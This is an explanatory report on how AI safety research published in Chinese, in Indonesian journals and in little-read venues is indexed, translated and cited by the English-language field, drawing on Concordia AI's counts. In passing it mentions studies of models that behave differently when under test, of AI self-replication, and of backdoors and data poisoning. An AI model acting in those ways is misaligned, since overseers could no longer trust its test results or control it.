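# How AI safety research in other languages and little-read journals reaches the field, or fails to

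## Where safety research is published and how readers find it

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The work ranges from testing whether language models refuse dangerous requests to theories of how people could keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Researchers in the field mostly read English and rely heavily on preprints, which are papers posted publicly before peer review. Other researchers write about the same problems in Chinese-language journals, reports from Chinese state institutes, Indonesian university journals and English-language journals with very few readers. How much of that writing reaches the field affects its evidence base, which is the set of studies that its researchers find, read and rely on to draw conclusions.

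In December 2024 Zhexin Zhang, Minlie Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing released *Agent-SafetyBench*, a test of how safely language models behave as agents that use tools to carry out tasks. They wrote it in English and posted it on arXiv, the free repository where most AI researchers post their preprints. People who follow Chinese work already knew of Huang's groups at Tsinghua, which Concordia AI named among the country's key safety research groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). English-language papers on agent safety now cite the benchmark, including *AgentDoG* (2026), which proposes a system for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents.

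Jiang, Yang and colleagues submitted their review, *A Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (2025), to the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* in April 2024, and it appeared 16 months later, in the August 2025 issue. The text is in Chinese, with an English title and abstract. It covers attacks known from earlier machine learning (inputs altered to fool a model, hidden triggers called backdoors, and poisoned training data), as well as newer threats and leaks of private data. Readers in China can find the journal through CNKI, the country's largest database of Chinese-language journals.

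The third case is a law article, *ASI and Cyberterrorism* (2025), in which Anakotta asks what would follow if terrorists controlled or sponsored the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people in all respects. Anakotta works at a Catholic university in Surabaya and published in *Alethea*, the journal of another Indonesian university's law faculty. The article is in English apart from an Indonesian abstract. Anakotta points out that Indonesia's 2018 terrorism law does not mention AI. The argument builds on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2017 model of catastrophe by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, both familiar reading in AI safety. Anakotta evidently follows the field's work, but AI safety researchers may not have read this article.

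### Language, venue and country

A paper's language, the visibility of the place where it appears and the country where its authors work can vary independently, so a single label such as "Chinese research" or "Indonesian research" obscures how these papers differ. The Tsinghua benchmark is Chinese research, written in English and available on a highly visible repository. Anakotta's article is also in English, but it appears in a low-visibility venue, which is a journal, repository or report series in any language that the main databases index poorly or that few researchers outside its country read. *Alethea* is also a regional journal, meaning that its authors and readers come mainly from one country or language area.

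*Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was written in Chinese at Peking University and covers alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. It is still easy to get, because it is in the ACL Anthology, an open archive of language-technology papers that researchers everywhere use, and it includes a pointer to a fuller version on arXiv. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* is also in Chinese, but Yi and Xie, who wrote it, work for Microsoft, an American company with a laboratory in Beijing.

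Indonesian journals also publish work by researchers in other countries. *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence* (Peters, 2024), which discusses the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, appeared in an Indonesian theology journal. Peters is a professor emeritus in Berkeley, California, and wrote in English. The article would therefore belong in a count of articles in Indonesian journals but not in a count of articles by researchers in Indonesia. Some papers come from two countries. *Exploring The Effectiveness of In-Context Methods in Human-Aligned Large Language Models* (Prathama, Purwarianti and Cahyawijaya, 2025) came from a university in Bandung and the London office of the AI company Cohere, and appeared in an Indonesian computing journal.

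It is useful to distinguish these properties because each obstacle has its own remedy. Translation helps with the review by Jiang and colleagues, but Anakotta's work is already in English and might benefit from better indexing instead. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) work mostly at Beijing institutes, but neither remedy would change much for their paper, *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, because it is already on arXiv in English.

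### What the field usually reads

AI safety researchers get most of their reading from a few places, chiefly arXiv. The large machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, publish peer-reviewed papers, many of which have already been on arXiv for months. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish research on their own websites. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical alignment work, carries arguments and early results that may never become papers.

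Forum posts and company pages belong to the grey literature, the reports, standards, white papers and posts that appear outside journals and conferences. Some of it is hard to find through scholarly databases. A forum post, for example, often has no DOI, the permanent identifier that databases use to link records, and no journal or conference to file it under. A librarian who searches a database for work on a question may never find a relevant post that insiders saw the day it appeared.

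A journal can therefore be well known to some researchers and unfamiliar to others. According to its sponsor, the Institute of Computing Technology, the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* was China's first academic journal in computing, dates from 1958 and is in the top class of the country's ranking of computing journals. A computer scientist in Beijing would not consider it obscure, but most alignment researchers in London or San Francisco have probably never opened it.

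### From publication to evidence

Before a paper can affect what a field believes, a database must index it and a researcher must find it through a search, a colleague or a newsletter. The researcher must then read and cite it, and someone drawing a conclusion must count it as evidence.

Indexing means that a scholarly database, a searchable collection of records of publications and their citations, holds an entry for the paper. Four databases matter most here:

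- CNKI, short for China National Knowledge Infrastructure, holds the full text of Chinese-language journals along with theses and conference papers.
- OpenAlex is a free database of scholarly works from around the world. Many counts of research, and many search tools, draw on its records.
- Scopus is a subscription database that belongs to the publisher Elsevier. Its reviewers choose which journals and other series to include.
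- Web of Science, from the company Clarivate, is also a subscription service with selected journals, and it grew out of the citation indexes of the 1960s.

A paper listed in a database can still be hard to find. The Institute of Computing Technology lists both CNKI and Scopus among the services that index its journal, so a reader who knows no Chinese can find the review by Jiang and colleagues. But Xi'an Jiaotong University's research portal, which lists the article as *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the journal's name as *Jisuanji Yanjiu yu Fazhan/Computer Research and Development*. A program comparing records might not match that with the English name on the journal's own site. A Chinese magazine site has a worse record for *Survey on Value Alignment Evaluation of AI Large Language Models* (Pu, He and Zhao, 2025). The suggested citation omits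 the journal name, and most of the words in the English abstract run together, so an exact search of the abstract for "value alignment" would fail.

The part of a search system that does retrieval, called the retriever, picks which documents a reader or a language model sees. It ranks documents by how well they match a query, and sometimes by other signals such as citations. Most people look only at the top results. Readers need time to read a paper, and they must know its language or have a translation. They then cite it only if they judge it relevant and sound enough to mention.

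The losses at these steps multiply. The figures in this table are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Papers left (invented) | Share that passes the step |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 100 | |
| Indexed | 50 | 50% |
| Retrieved | 30 | 60% |
| Read | 15 | 50% |
| Cited | 3 | 20% |

At every step but the last, at least half of the remaining papers get through, but only 3 in 100 are cited (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03). If a database indexed all 100 papers and the other shares stayed the same, searches would retrieve 60, and people would read 30 and cite 6. The number of cited papers would double, but 94 would still go uncited. The other shares might change, however, because papers that were missing from the index may also be harder to match with a query or harder to read.

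By the same arithmetic, two groups of equally good papers can receive different numbers of citations. Suppose another 100 invented papers come from well-known venues. A database indexes 90% of them, searches retrieve 80% of those, and people read 60% of what they retrieve. If readers cite one in five of the papers they read, the same rate as before, about 9 papers get a citation, nearly three times as many as in the table. A low citation count alone therefore does not show whether readers rejected a paper or never saw it. Some of the 97 uncited papers in the table would deserve no citation, since researchers ought to pass over weak or irrelevant work.

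Counting as evidence is a stricter test than citation, because an author can mention a paper in an introduction without relying on it. A systematic review searches for all studies on a question by stated rules and weighs them together, so leaving one out can change the answer. A paper can also skip the early steps when a colleague sends it or a newsletter translates it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI.

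Authors in China seem to need less of such help to find work in English. Of the first hundred references in the review by Jiang and colleagues, 62 are arXiv preprints and only three are Chinese-language articles, all from the journal that published the review. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding remarks on how closely the report's Chinese authors follow foreign work. The report cites Stanford's annual AI Index and a paper from a German security research centre.

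### What 人工智能安全 means

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) makes AI safety research harder to search for because it means both "safety" and "security". 人工智能安全, the Chinese name for the subject, therefore covers both AI safety, which Concordia AI defines as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security, which it defines as keeping AI systems from attack and compromise. When a Chinese text doesn't make clear which is meant, Concordia translates the term as "AI safety/security".

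In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm, an idea borrowed from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety is about what a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about what threats in the surroundings may do to the system. A car whose cameras misjudge the road has a safety problem even if nothing in it is broken. A car that someone can take over remotely has a security problem, which becomes a safety problem once the brakes fail. Engineers call joint work on the two "safety-security co-assurance", and a literal Chinese translation uses 安全 for both "safety" and "security". Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wrote the article in Chinese and added a complete English version, partly for indexing and international readers.

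The choice between "safety" and "security" in English titles and abstracts does not closely follow a paper's subject. One Chinese article has the English title *Large Model Safety and Practice from Multiple Perspectives*, but its English abstract uses "security". The article deals partly with aligning models to human values, which English speakers would call safety. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "security" for a general framework of language model risks. A 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), described in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, has "Security Risks" in its English title.

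Official and policy documents also vary between "safety" and "security" in English. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" throughout, even in passages on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The Chinese standards committee TC260 used "safety" in the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but the framework's opening principle calls for equal emphasis on "development and security". ChinAI used both words in its title for the 2025 report.

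A researcher who searches English titles for "safety" would find the TC260 framework but miss the 2021 paper on general intelligence, although the paper is closer to what most alignment researchers study. Adding "security" to the search would find the paper, but also a lot of ordinary work on network defence. Searching in Chinese does not solve the problem, because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", and readers have to check the content to tell which is meant. The word appears in the names of Chinese standards for car cybersecurity, and Jin and Liu (2025) use it in *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence* when they call value alignment one of the core problems of AI 安全.

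English usage is also inconsistent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes technical and policy writers who use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, and cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which counts malicious use as a safety matter. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Zhao proposes that Chinese authors keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 (*ānbǎo*), now a common word for guards and protection, for security, while leaving the official names of laws and standards unchanged. Zhao concedes that the old usage is fixed in law, textbooks and professional qualifications. Even if authors adopted the proposal, papers already in the databases would keep the old wording.

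Any count of Chinese safety papers, such as Concordia's, also depends on how safety is defined. Concordia includes work on the resistance of frontier AI to adversarial attack but excludes work on the data security of AI models. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and narrow systems with dangerous abilities. By that rule, much of the review by Jiang and colleagues would count as AI safety, but its pages on privacy probably would not. A search of English titles for "safety" would miss the whole review.

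## Four views of what the field misses

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that AI safety draws so heavily on English-language work. Some think the field misses little that is important, because researchers publish their important results in English. Others think the omission is systematic and skews what the field believes. Some people expect cheap machine translation and AI search to remove the language barrier, while others expect the same tools to entrench it. Most of the named advocates of these views write about science in general. The main exception is the newsletter Logogram, which covers what Chinese scientists think about AI risk.

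### Important results appear in English anyway

Studies that compare science across countries often leave out research in languages other than English. Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) did so in *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, which used tens of millions of articles to measure which countries lead in science, including AI. One reason they give is that no database comprehensively indexes academic publications in many languages, and matching topics across languages would be hard even with one. They also put English at 80% to 95% of academic publishing, depending on the field, and say its share is growing. Finally, they consider China's rise within English-language science worth studying in its own right.

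Lockhart and colleagues concede that limiting an international analysis to one language biases it, and that their data leave out a robust Chinese-language publishing industry. They do not argue that other languages contain nothing important, but their results lend the view some support. In English articles alone, they found that China took the lead about a decade ago in "emerging" areas, where related ideas are converging and attention is growing fast. That was well before China led in the number of papers, so someone who read only English could have seen the change coming. But their data could not include an important result published only in Chinese.

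Career incentives are another reason to expect important work to appear in English. Amano, Bowker and Burton-Jones want science to become multilingual, but they observe in *AI-mediated translation presents two possible futures for academic publishing* (2025) that the way institutions assess scientists pushes them to publish in English, even where few people speak it. An author with a strong result has the most to gain from publishing in English. The Tsinghua group's English-language benchmark for AI agents fits that pattern.

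Some authors may want to publish in English and fail. Bowker (2025), in *Multilingual Scholarly Publishing and Artificial Intelligence Translation Tools*, cites a survey by Amano and others in which non-native speakers spent a median of about 51% more time writing a paper in English and were about 2.5 times as likely to have papers rejected. AI writing tools may reduce these difficulties, and *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) suggests that many authors are trying them. If so, the view that important results reach English may become more accurate than it was a few years ago.

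The quality of the work that AI safety misses matters as much as the amount. Logogram found the 2021 Chinese paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence muddled. The paper proposes giving AI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, but its next paragraph describes recreating human values this way as extremely difficult. A commenter on the post called the Chinese thinking "narrow and shallow" but also asked how healthy the wider Chinese field was, since the post covers only three senior scientists.

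### The omission is systematic

Critics of English-only science argue that the papers a field misses differ from the ones people read. This matters because a field could miss many papers without changing its conclusions much if they were a random sample of all research.

Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025) argue in *A smack of all neighbouring languages* that commercial publishers in North America and Europe want papers to be "international", which in practice means close to the research agendas that already dominate. The word also increasingly means "English", and people treat being international and being in English as signs of quality. So an author who wants to publish in an English-language journal has a reason to pick a question its editors already care about, while work on local questions stays in local journals. Pradier and colleagues see the dominance of English in medicine, natural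 science and engineering as a warning sign of an "epistemological monoculture", in which researchers everywhere depend on the same theories and methods.

They also disagree with Lockhart and colleagues about the trend. In the Dimensions database, the English share of papers fell from about 94% in 1990 to 86% in 2023. Part of that fall reflects better indexing of journals in other languages, so it does not prove that authors moved away from English. English is still nearly universal in the natural sciences and engineering, where Pradier and colleagues place computing, but other languages have a larger share in the social sciences and humanities, which include law. Their argument may therefore apply more to research on AI law and policy than to technical safety work.

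The Helsinki Initiative, a campaign for multilingual research that dates from 2019, makes a case based on local needs. It asks governments, universities, funders, libraries and researchers to adopt three recommendations:

- Share research results for the full benefit of society.
- Protect national infrastructure for publishing locally relevant research, which the initiative considers fragile.
- Promote language diversity in research assessment, evaluation and funding.

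The campaign also objects when a country favours its national language over English, according to PubMet's *Helsinki Initiative for Multilingualism in Scholarly Communication*. The Helsinki Initiative's *Multilingualism as a key challenge for Open Science and Research Assessment* concedes that research in physics and chemistry often depends less on local context, but holds that multilingualism matters in every field. These arguments are mostly about who can use research. An Indonesian article on AI law could be useful to Indonesian judges even if it would not change what AI safety researchers elsewhere believe.

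People who don't read Chinese sometimes assume that China has no conversation about AI risk, which the newsletter Logogram calls "quite silly". Its example is Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst who told a US congressional hearing in June 2025 of his "suspicion" that China had no parallel conversation about the risks. Mahnken was more worried that the United States would move too slowly. A mistaken belief about Chinese scientists can thus be used to argue for faster AI development.

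Most of Logogram's evidence is in Chinese, including many speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, now chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a machine "superbrain" that could surpass people. He was hopeful but unsure whether humanity would meet "angels or devils". Zhang Bo, a founder of China's AI field, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops its own consciousness. These statements are good evidence against Mahnken's suspicion but weaker evidence that the field's technical conclusions would change, since Logogram finds much of the thinking fuzzy.

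### Translation and AI search will remove the barrier

In *AI's Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers* (Leslie, 2025), the Johns Hopkins computer scientist Philipp Koehn calls machine translation "the big success story in AI". Amano and colleagues give the fullest argument for what it could do for science. They think that science has stayed centred on English largely because translation is slow and costly, and that AI can make it quick and cheap.

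Amano and colleagues describe two possible futures. In one, journals continue to publish in English, and people with limited English use AI to translate their own papers and to read other people's. In the other, journals publish in any language and readers do the translating. The first would be easier for a safety researcher who reads only English, because a Chinese author's paper would already be in English. Amano and colleagues prefer the second. They argue that in the English-centred future, only people with limited English would bear the burden of translation and its errors, and other languages might never develop words for new scientific ideas.

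Some projects already translate work that English readers would otherwise miss. ChinaXiv Translations collects new papers every day from ChinaXiv, a Chinese preprint repository, and translates them into English automatically, according to its *Help & FAQ*. In geoscience, *Lost in non-translation* asks for overlooked papers that AI translation could bring into the English literature, including early statements of ideas that geologists now accept or debate, and data that could help current research, such as a Russian paper on what lies beneath the Aswan High Dam. The geoscience project needs people who already know which papers matter. ChinaXiv Translations doesn't, but its readers must find the few relevant papers among everything it translates.

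AI search tools might help with this. *'GenAI' Literature Search Tools and Scholarly Diversity* (Chandler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) found that they returned work from a wider range of countries than traditional databases did, but tested them only on topics in higher education.

Amano and colleagues say their hopes depend on search systems that match a query in one language with papers in another, and on institutions no longer rewarding English above other languages. Subject experts would still need to catch implausible translations. They also write that it is unclear whether people with good tools would find and read papers in unfamiliar languages as often as papers in English. Bowker, one of the three, argued later in 2025 that the harm to the climate from building AI translation for every language currently outweighs the benefits. This objection to covering every language leaves open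 how much the tools could do for Chinese.

### The same tools will entrench the barrier

An AI tool cannot find a paper that is missing from the collection it searches. Lai Ma, whose argument Bowker reports, applies this to Scopus AI, the search assistant built into Scopus. Scopus contains mainly English-language journals from North America and Western Europe, so the assistant's summaries and reading lists have the same focus. A researcher who uses it might save hours and still see nothing from a journal like *Alethea*.

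Tools that search more widely may still favour highly cited papers. Chandler and colleagues found this bias in both AI tools and traditional databases. *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (2023) links it to the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for how recognition goes to those who already have it. Highly cited papers appear near the top of search results, so more people read and cite them, which keeps them there. A good paper in a little-read venue may never get its first few citations. The 2023 paper describes an early chatbot and is a poor guide to current systems, but the same feedback could affect any tool that ranks by citations.

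In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid papers' citation counts and real authors from eleven language models, but the models still favoured many of the same papers. They conclude that equal retrieval would not fix this, since the models share preferences about content. But all the papers came from one machine learning topic on arXiv, and the experiment did not vary language, so it leaves open whether the models would neglect a translated Chinese paper.

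RealKM's *Are chatbots widening the digital language gap?* (2026) reports a warning from Johns Hopkins researchers that chatbots handle English and other dominant languages well but often sideline minority languages, which could leave people in "information cocoons". Chinese has far more text online than most languages, so the warning may apply more to Indonesian than to Chinese, and more still to smaller languages.

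*AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024) gives a broader reason for concern. It analyzed 67.9 million papers and found that scientists who adopted AI published more and were cited more, but research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Much of that narrowing may come from AI's appeal in established fields with plenty of data. The analysis covers the use of AI in research generally, so it offers little evidence on whether search tools hide work in other languages.

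When authors use AI to write in English, peer reviewers may associate signs of AI writing with an author's country and judge the paper less fairly, according to research described in Stanford HAI's *How language bias persists in scientific publishing despite AI tools*. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) suggests that AI could make publishing easier for non-native speakers while strengthening English norms as "an implicit standard of scientific legitimacy".

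Recent rules at two preprint repositories also favour English. Since February 2026 arXiv has required a full English version of every new paper; before that, an English abstract was enough. The translation news outlet Slator reports that arXiv made the change to help volunteer moderators, who cannot read every language, and to make papers more accessible. The blog idrissi.eu calls the rule a "soft ban" on scientific publishing in other languages. Authors may translate with AI, but Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, considers the results "good but not good enough", according to a news summary on Slashdot. Only about 1% of arXiv's papers are in other languages, so the direct effect is small.

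SSRN, a repository with many papers in law and the social sciences, went further. *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?* (2026) explains that SSRN has refused non-English papers since December 2025, even those with an English abstract, because of rising volume and concerns about research integrity. Cheap translation makes such rules easier for authors to meet, and probably easier for repositories to justify. A Chinese author can now post on the site that AI safety researchers use most, but only by translating the paper.

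### The questions in dispute

A person could believe both that the field misses important Chinese work today and that translation will soon fix this. But if the field misses little important work, the effect of AI tools on its conclusions matters much less. The views differ on six factual questions.

| Question | Finding | View it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Does relevant work exist outside English? | Important safety results have no English version | The field misses little |
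| | Chinese and regional work mostly restates English papers | The omission skews beliefs |
| Do databases hide it? | Ordinary English searches find most of it | The omission is systematic |
| Do researchers cite it? | They cite it as often as similar work in well-known English venues | The omission is systematic |
| Would it alter conclusions? | Adding it changes an important conclusion | The field misses little |
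| | Adding it leaves conclusions as they were | The omission skews beliefs |
| Is translation adequate? | Experts find frequent errors that change a paper's claims | Tools will remove the barrier |
| What do AI tools retrieve? | They rarely return relevant work from low-visibility venues | Tools will remove the barrier |
| | They return it more often than older databases, and researchers go on to cite it | Tools will entrench the barrier |

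The most important question about what the field misses now is whether the overlooked research would change its conclusions. English readers could miss a thousand Chinese papers without being misled if the papers only repeated what those readers already knew, but a single overlooked experiment could overturn a result. Researchers in medicine and conservation have tested how including studies in other languages affects reviews, but their findings may not apply to AI safety.

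Accurate translation would not be enough to prove the optimists about AI tools right, because a reader must find a paper before translating it. More varied search results would not be enough either if researchers still cited only the familiar papers among them.

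## What Chinese researchers publish on AI safety, and in which language

Chinese researchers write about AI safety in English-language preprints and conference papers, in Chinese-language journals, and in Chinese-language reports and standards, many of them from state institutes. The English papers are the easiest to survey. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, keeps a database of frontier safety papers by Chinese authors, and most of them seem to be in English. Nobody appears to have made a full count of the Chinese-language writing.

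### How Concordia AI counts papers

For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It kept only papers about frontier AI, mainly large models and models for scientific research. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 counted as frontier models, but the older GPT-3 did not. Concordia chose this rule to give the dataset clear boundaries and acknowledged that it excluded many safety papers about smaller models.

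Concordia identified the leading research groups through "anchor authors", the last two or three people named on each paper. In computer science these are often the senior researchers who guided the work. A group made the list if at least one member was an anchor author on at least three papers in the dataset. The rule favours groups with one very productive leader. A laboratory where three professors had each supervised two different papers would have six papers and still miss the list.

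By this method Concordia found 11 key groups in 2024, two fewer than in October 2023, although Chinese groups were publishing much more. The list shrank because Concordia had raised its standard. It dropped five groups with too few recent papers, merged two Tsinghua groups whose safety work Minlie Huang led, and added four others. One of the four, a ByteDance team, did its safety research in the United States, so "Chinese" in this dataset can refer to a company's origin as well as to where people work.

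Eight of the 11 groups had an anchor author who had won or been nominated for a best paper award at a major machine learning conference, or who ranked among the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. Concordia took this as a sign that the groups' future safety work would be good, though it called the measures incomplete and slow to reflect change. Both measures cover a person's research in general, so they are weak evidence about the safety papers. The major conferences also publish in English, so a scholar who wrote mainly in Chinese would have had little chance of an award.

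### What the English papers cover

Concordia counted an average of six papers a month over the seven months to about October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next six. Alignment was the most common subject. Teams at ByteDance and Fudan University worked on "unlearning", or removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put one of ByteDance's papers on its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023, so at least some of this work reached readers abroad quickly. Other groups studied how well models and agents resist attack, or how to mark AI-written text so people can identify it later.

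Several groups built safety tests. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, checks language models for signs of power-seeking and self-awareness. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab made a benchmark that covers cyberattacks and misuse in biology and chemistry. Another of its benchmarks, FLAMES, adds Chinese values such as harmony to the usual tests of harmlessness.

Concordia found little work on interpretability, the effort to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. This was partly because it had excluded papers that used models smaller than the frontier ones, as much interpretability research does. The 2024 figures therefore do not necessarily mean that Chinese researchers neglected the subject.

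Concordia released a 2026 edition of the report on July 14, with a companion website for exploring the papers and groups, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The count rose from around 36 papers for June 2025 to 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia now lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

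| Period | Papers a month | Key groups listed |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 (average) | 6 | 13 |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 (average) | nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The early figures are averages and the later ones are totals for single months, so an unusually busy April could exaggerate the trend. A larger share of safety papers may also meet the frontier rule now than in 2023, when more researchers still experimented on small models. Even so, output has clearly grown several times over.

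Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast Cognitive Revolution, visited China in July 2026 and went through Concordia's database for *Nathan Goes to China*. He describes growth of more than tenfold, from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 in mid-2026. Concordia gave a monthly average of six for 2023, which makes the rise to April 2026 about nine-and-a-half-fold. Labenz also compares Chinese output with an American figure of 50 to a few hundred papers a month, but he got that range by asking chatbots, and it is little better than a guess.

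Concordia does not seem to have published a breakdown of its papers by language. The eight published papers that Labenz names all have English titles, and they include:

- *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), on whether AI systems can copy themselves.
- *Evaluation Faking* (2025), on models that behave differently when they are under test.
- *When Alignment Fails* (2025), on attacks against models that control robots, and *STRONG-VLA* (2026), in which the same group trained such models to resist interference before teaching them their tasks.
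- *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026), on the gap between a model's compliant answers and what its internal representations contain.

These titles cannot show what share of the database is in English, because an English-speaking podcaster would pick papers in English. But together with the Tsinghua benchmark for AI agents and the career incentives to publish in English, they suggest that nearly all of the database is in English.

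Labenz thinks that almost every one of these papers has a close American counterpart. *R²AI* (2025), whose senior author directs Shanghai AI Lab, cites the Western research programme "Guaranteed Safe AI" in its first paragraph. If Labenz is right, the field already has access to most of what Chinese groups find about frontier models, and much of it will look familiar. But he chose the titles to illustrate the overlap and had not studied every paper closely. Two papers on the same question can still reach different answers, and readers can't tell from the titles whether they did.

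A foreign reader who follows only published papers will miss some of the Chinese work. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers named hubs in Berkeley and London as models, and the only account he could find was Tsinghua's own announcement in Chinese. At another event in July, he saw a talk on confining dangerous knowledge to particular parts of a model so that its developer could switch those parts off. It resembled work that the American company AE Studio had done with Anthropic, but searches in English and Chinese turned up no paper. Attention between the two countries is also uneven. According to Labenz, one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussion of AI safety and reports on it every day.

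The large share of universities on Concordia's list may help explain why so much of the work is published as papers in English. University researchers need papers for their careers. In the United States, nonprofits and independent researchers produce many of the field's forum posts and informal reports, but China has few such groups or researchers. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", according to a summary in EconoTimes. China's counterpart to the West's grey literature on safety comes mainly from the state.

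### What appears in Chinese-language journals

Chinese-language journals seem to carry more reviews and arguments than new experiments. Jiang and colleagues reviewed attacks and privacy leaks, and Pu and colleagues reviewed ways to test value alignment. Jia and colleagues set out a general framework for managing the risks of language models, and Zhao argued about the word 安全. These few articles can't prove a pattern, but such a pattern would fit the incentives to publish new results in English. Reviews in Chinese serve students, engineers and officials at home.

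If the pattern holds, someone who reads only English misses few experiments by skipping these journals, and more often misses evidence about what influential people in China believe. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on the committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, the same article that Logogram later found muddled. They summarised possible approaches to alignment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early and widely read list of research problems, and the book *Life 3.0*. Alignment researchers abroad would have learned little about alignment from the article, but they would have found out that two government advisers were reading the same books they were, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

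Chinese-language journals also publish articles by officials. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six categories of AI risk in *Cybersecurity Magazine*, a journal affiliated with China's internet regulator. Chen began with political security, warning that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could cause unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI development.

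*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) treats Chen's essay as the clearest evidence that Chinese and American officials are arguing about different things. Americans weigh safety against how fast to advance models that nobody can yet fully evaluate. In China the tradeoff is between speed and control, and the Party's immediate worry is that the spread of AI could weaken its command of information and social order. Lee notes that 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", which blurs the line between risks from frontier models and risks to the regime.

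But an article published on November 16, 2026 in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), came much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad. It warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI aims that conflict with human expectations and endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, says no outlet of such authority has used stronger words about existential risk, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The translation is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the key term, 智能爆发, as a looser "intelligence burst", which need not mean that AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

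An English-only reader may also miss the work of legal scholars. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that by the spring of 2024, scholars had drafted unofficial versions of a national AI law, with special oversight for the largest general-purpose models and a requirement that artificial general intelligence align with human values. A third group of scholars, at Nanjing University, has since produced a model law, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These drafts have no legal force, but they show which safety duties Chinese legal scholars consider workable.

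There is no reliable figure for how much safety research exists only in Chinese, and producing one would be laborious. A search of CNKI could add terms such as 价值对齐 ("value alignment") and 大模型安全 ("large model safety/security") to 人工智能安全, but someone would still have to sort the results by a consistent definition of safety. Concordia's frontier-only rule would be a poor choice, since an article on law or terminology may not study any model.

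### Tests and reports from CAICT

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, writes policy reports and tests models, so its publications contain some data foreign readers could use. In November 2023 it published a report on governing large models, and in April 2024 it released the first results of a test series called the AI Safety Benchmark. CAICT is one of several Chinese testers. Concordia had recorded more than 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations by the end of 2024, according to its review of that year in *AI Safety in China*.

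CAICT's 2025 governance report includes results on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. All fifteen models tested had hallucination rates above 10%, though the rates varied widely. Jeffrey Ding had read half of the report when he wrote about it in ChinAI, and these were the only results from the safety benchmark in that half. A foreign reader could compare the rates with Western ones only if the tests were similar.

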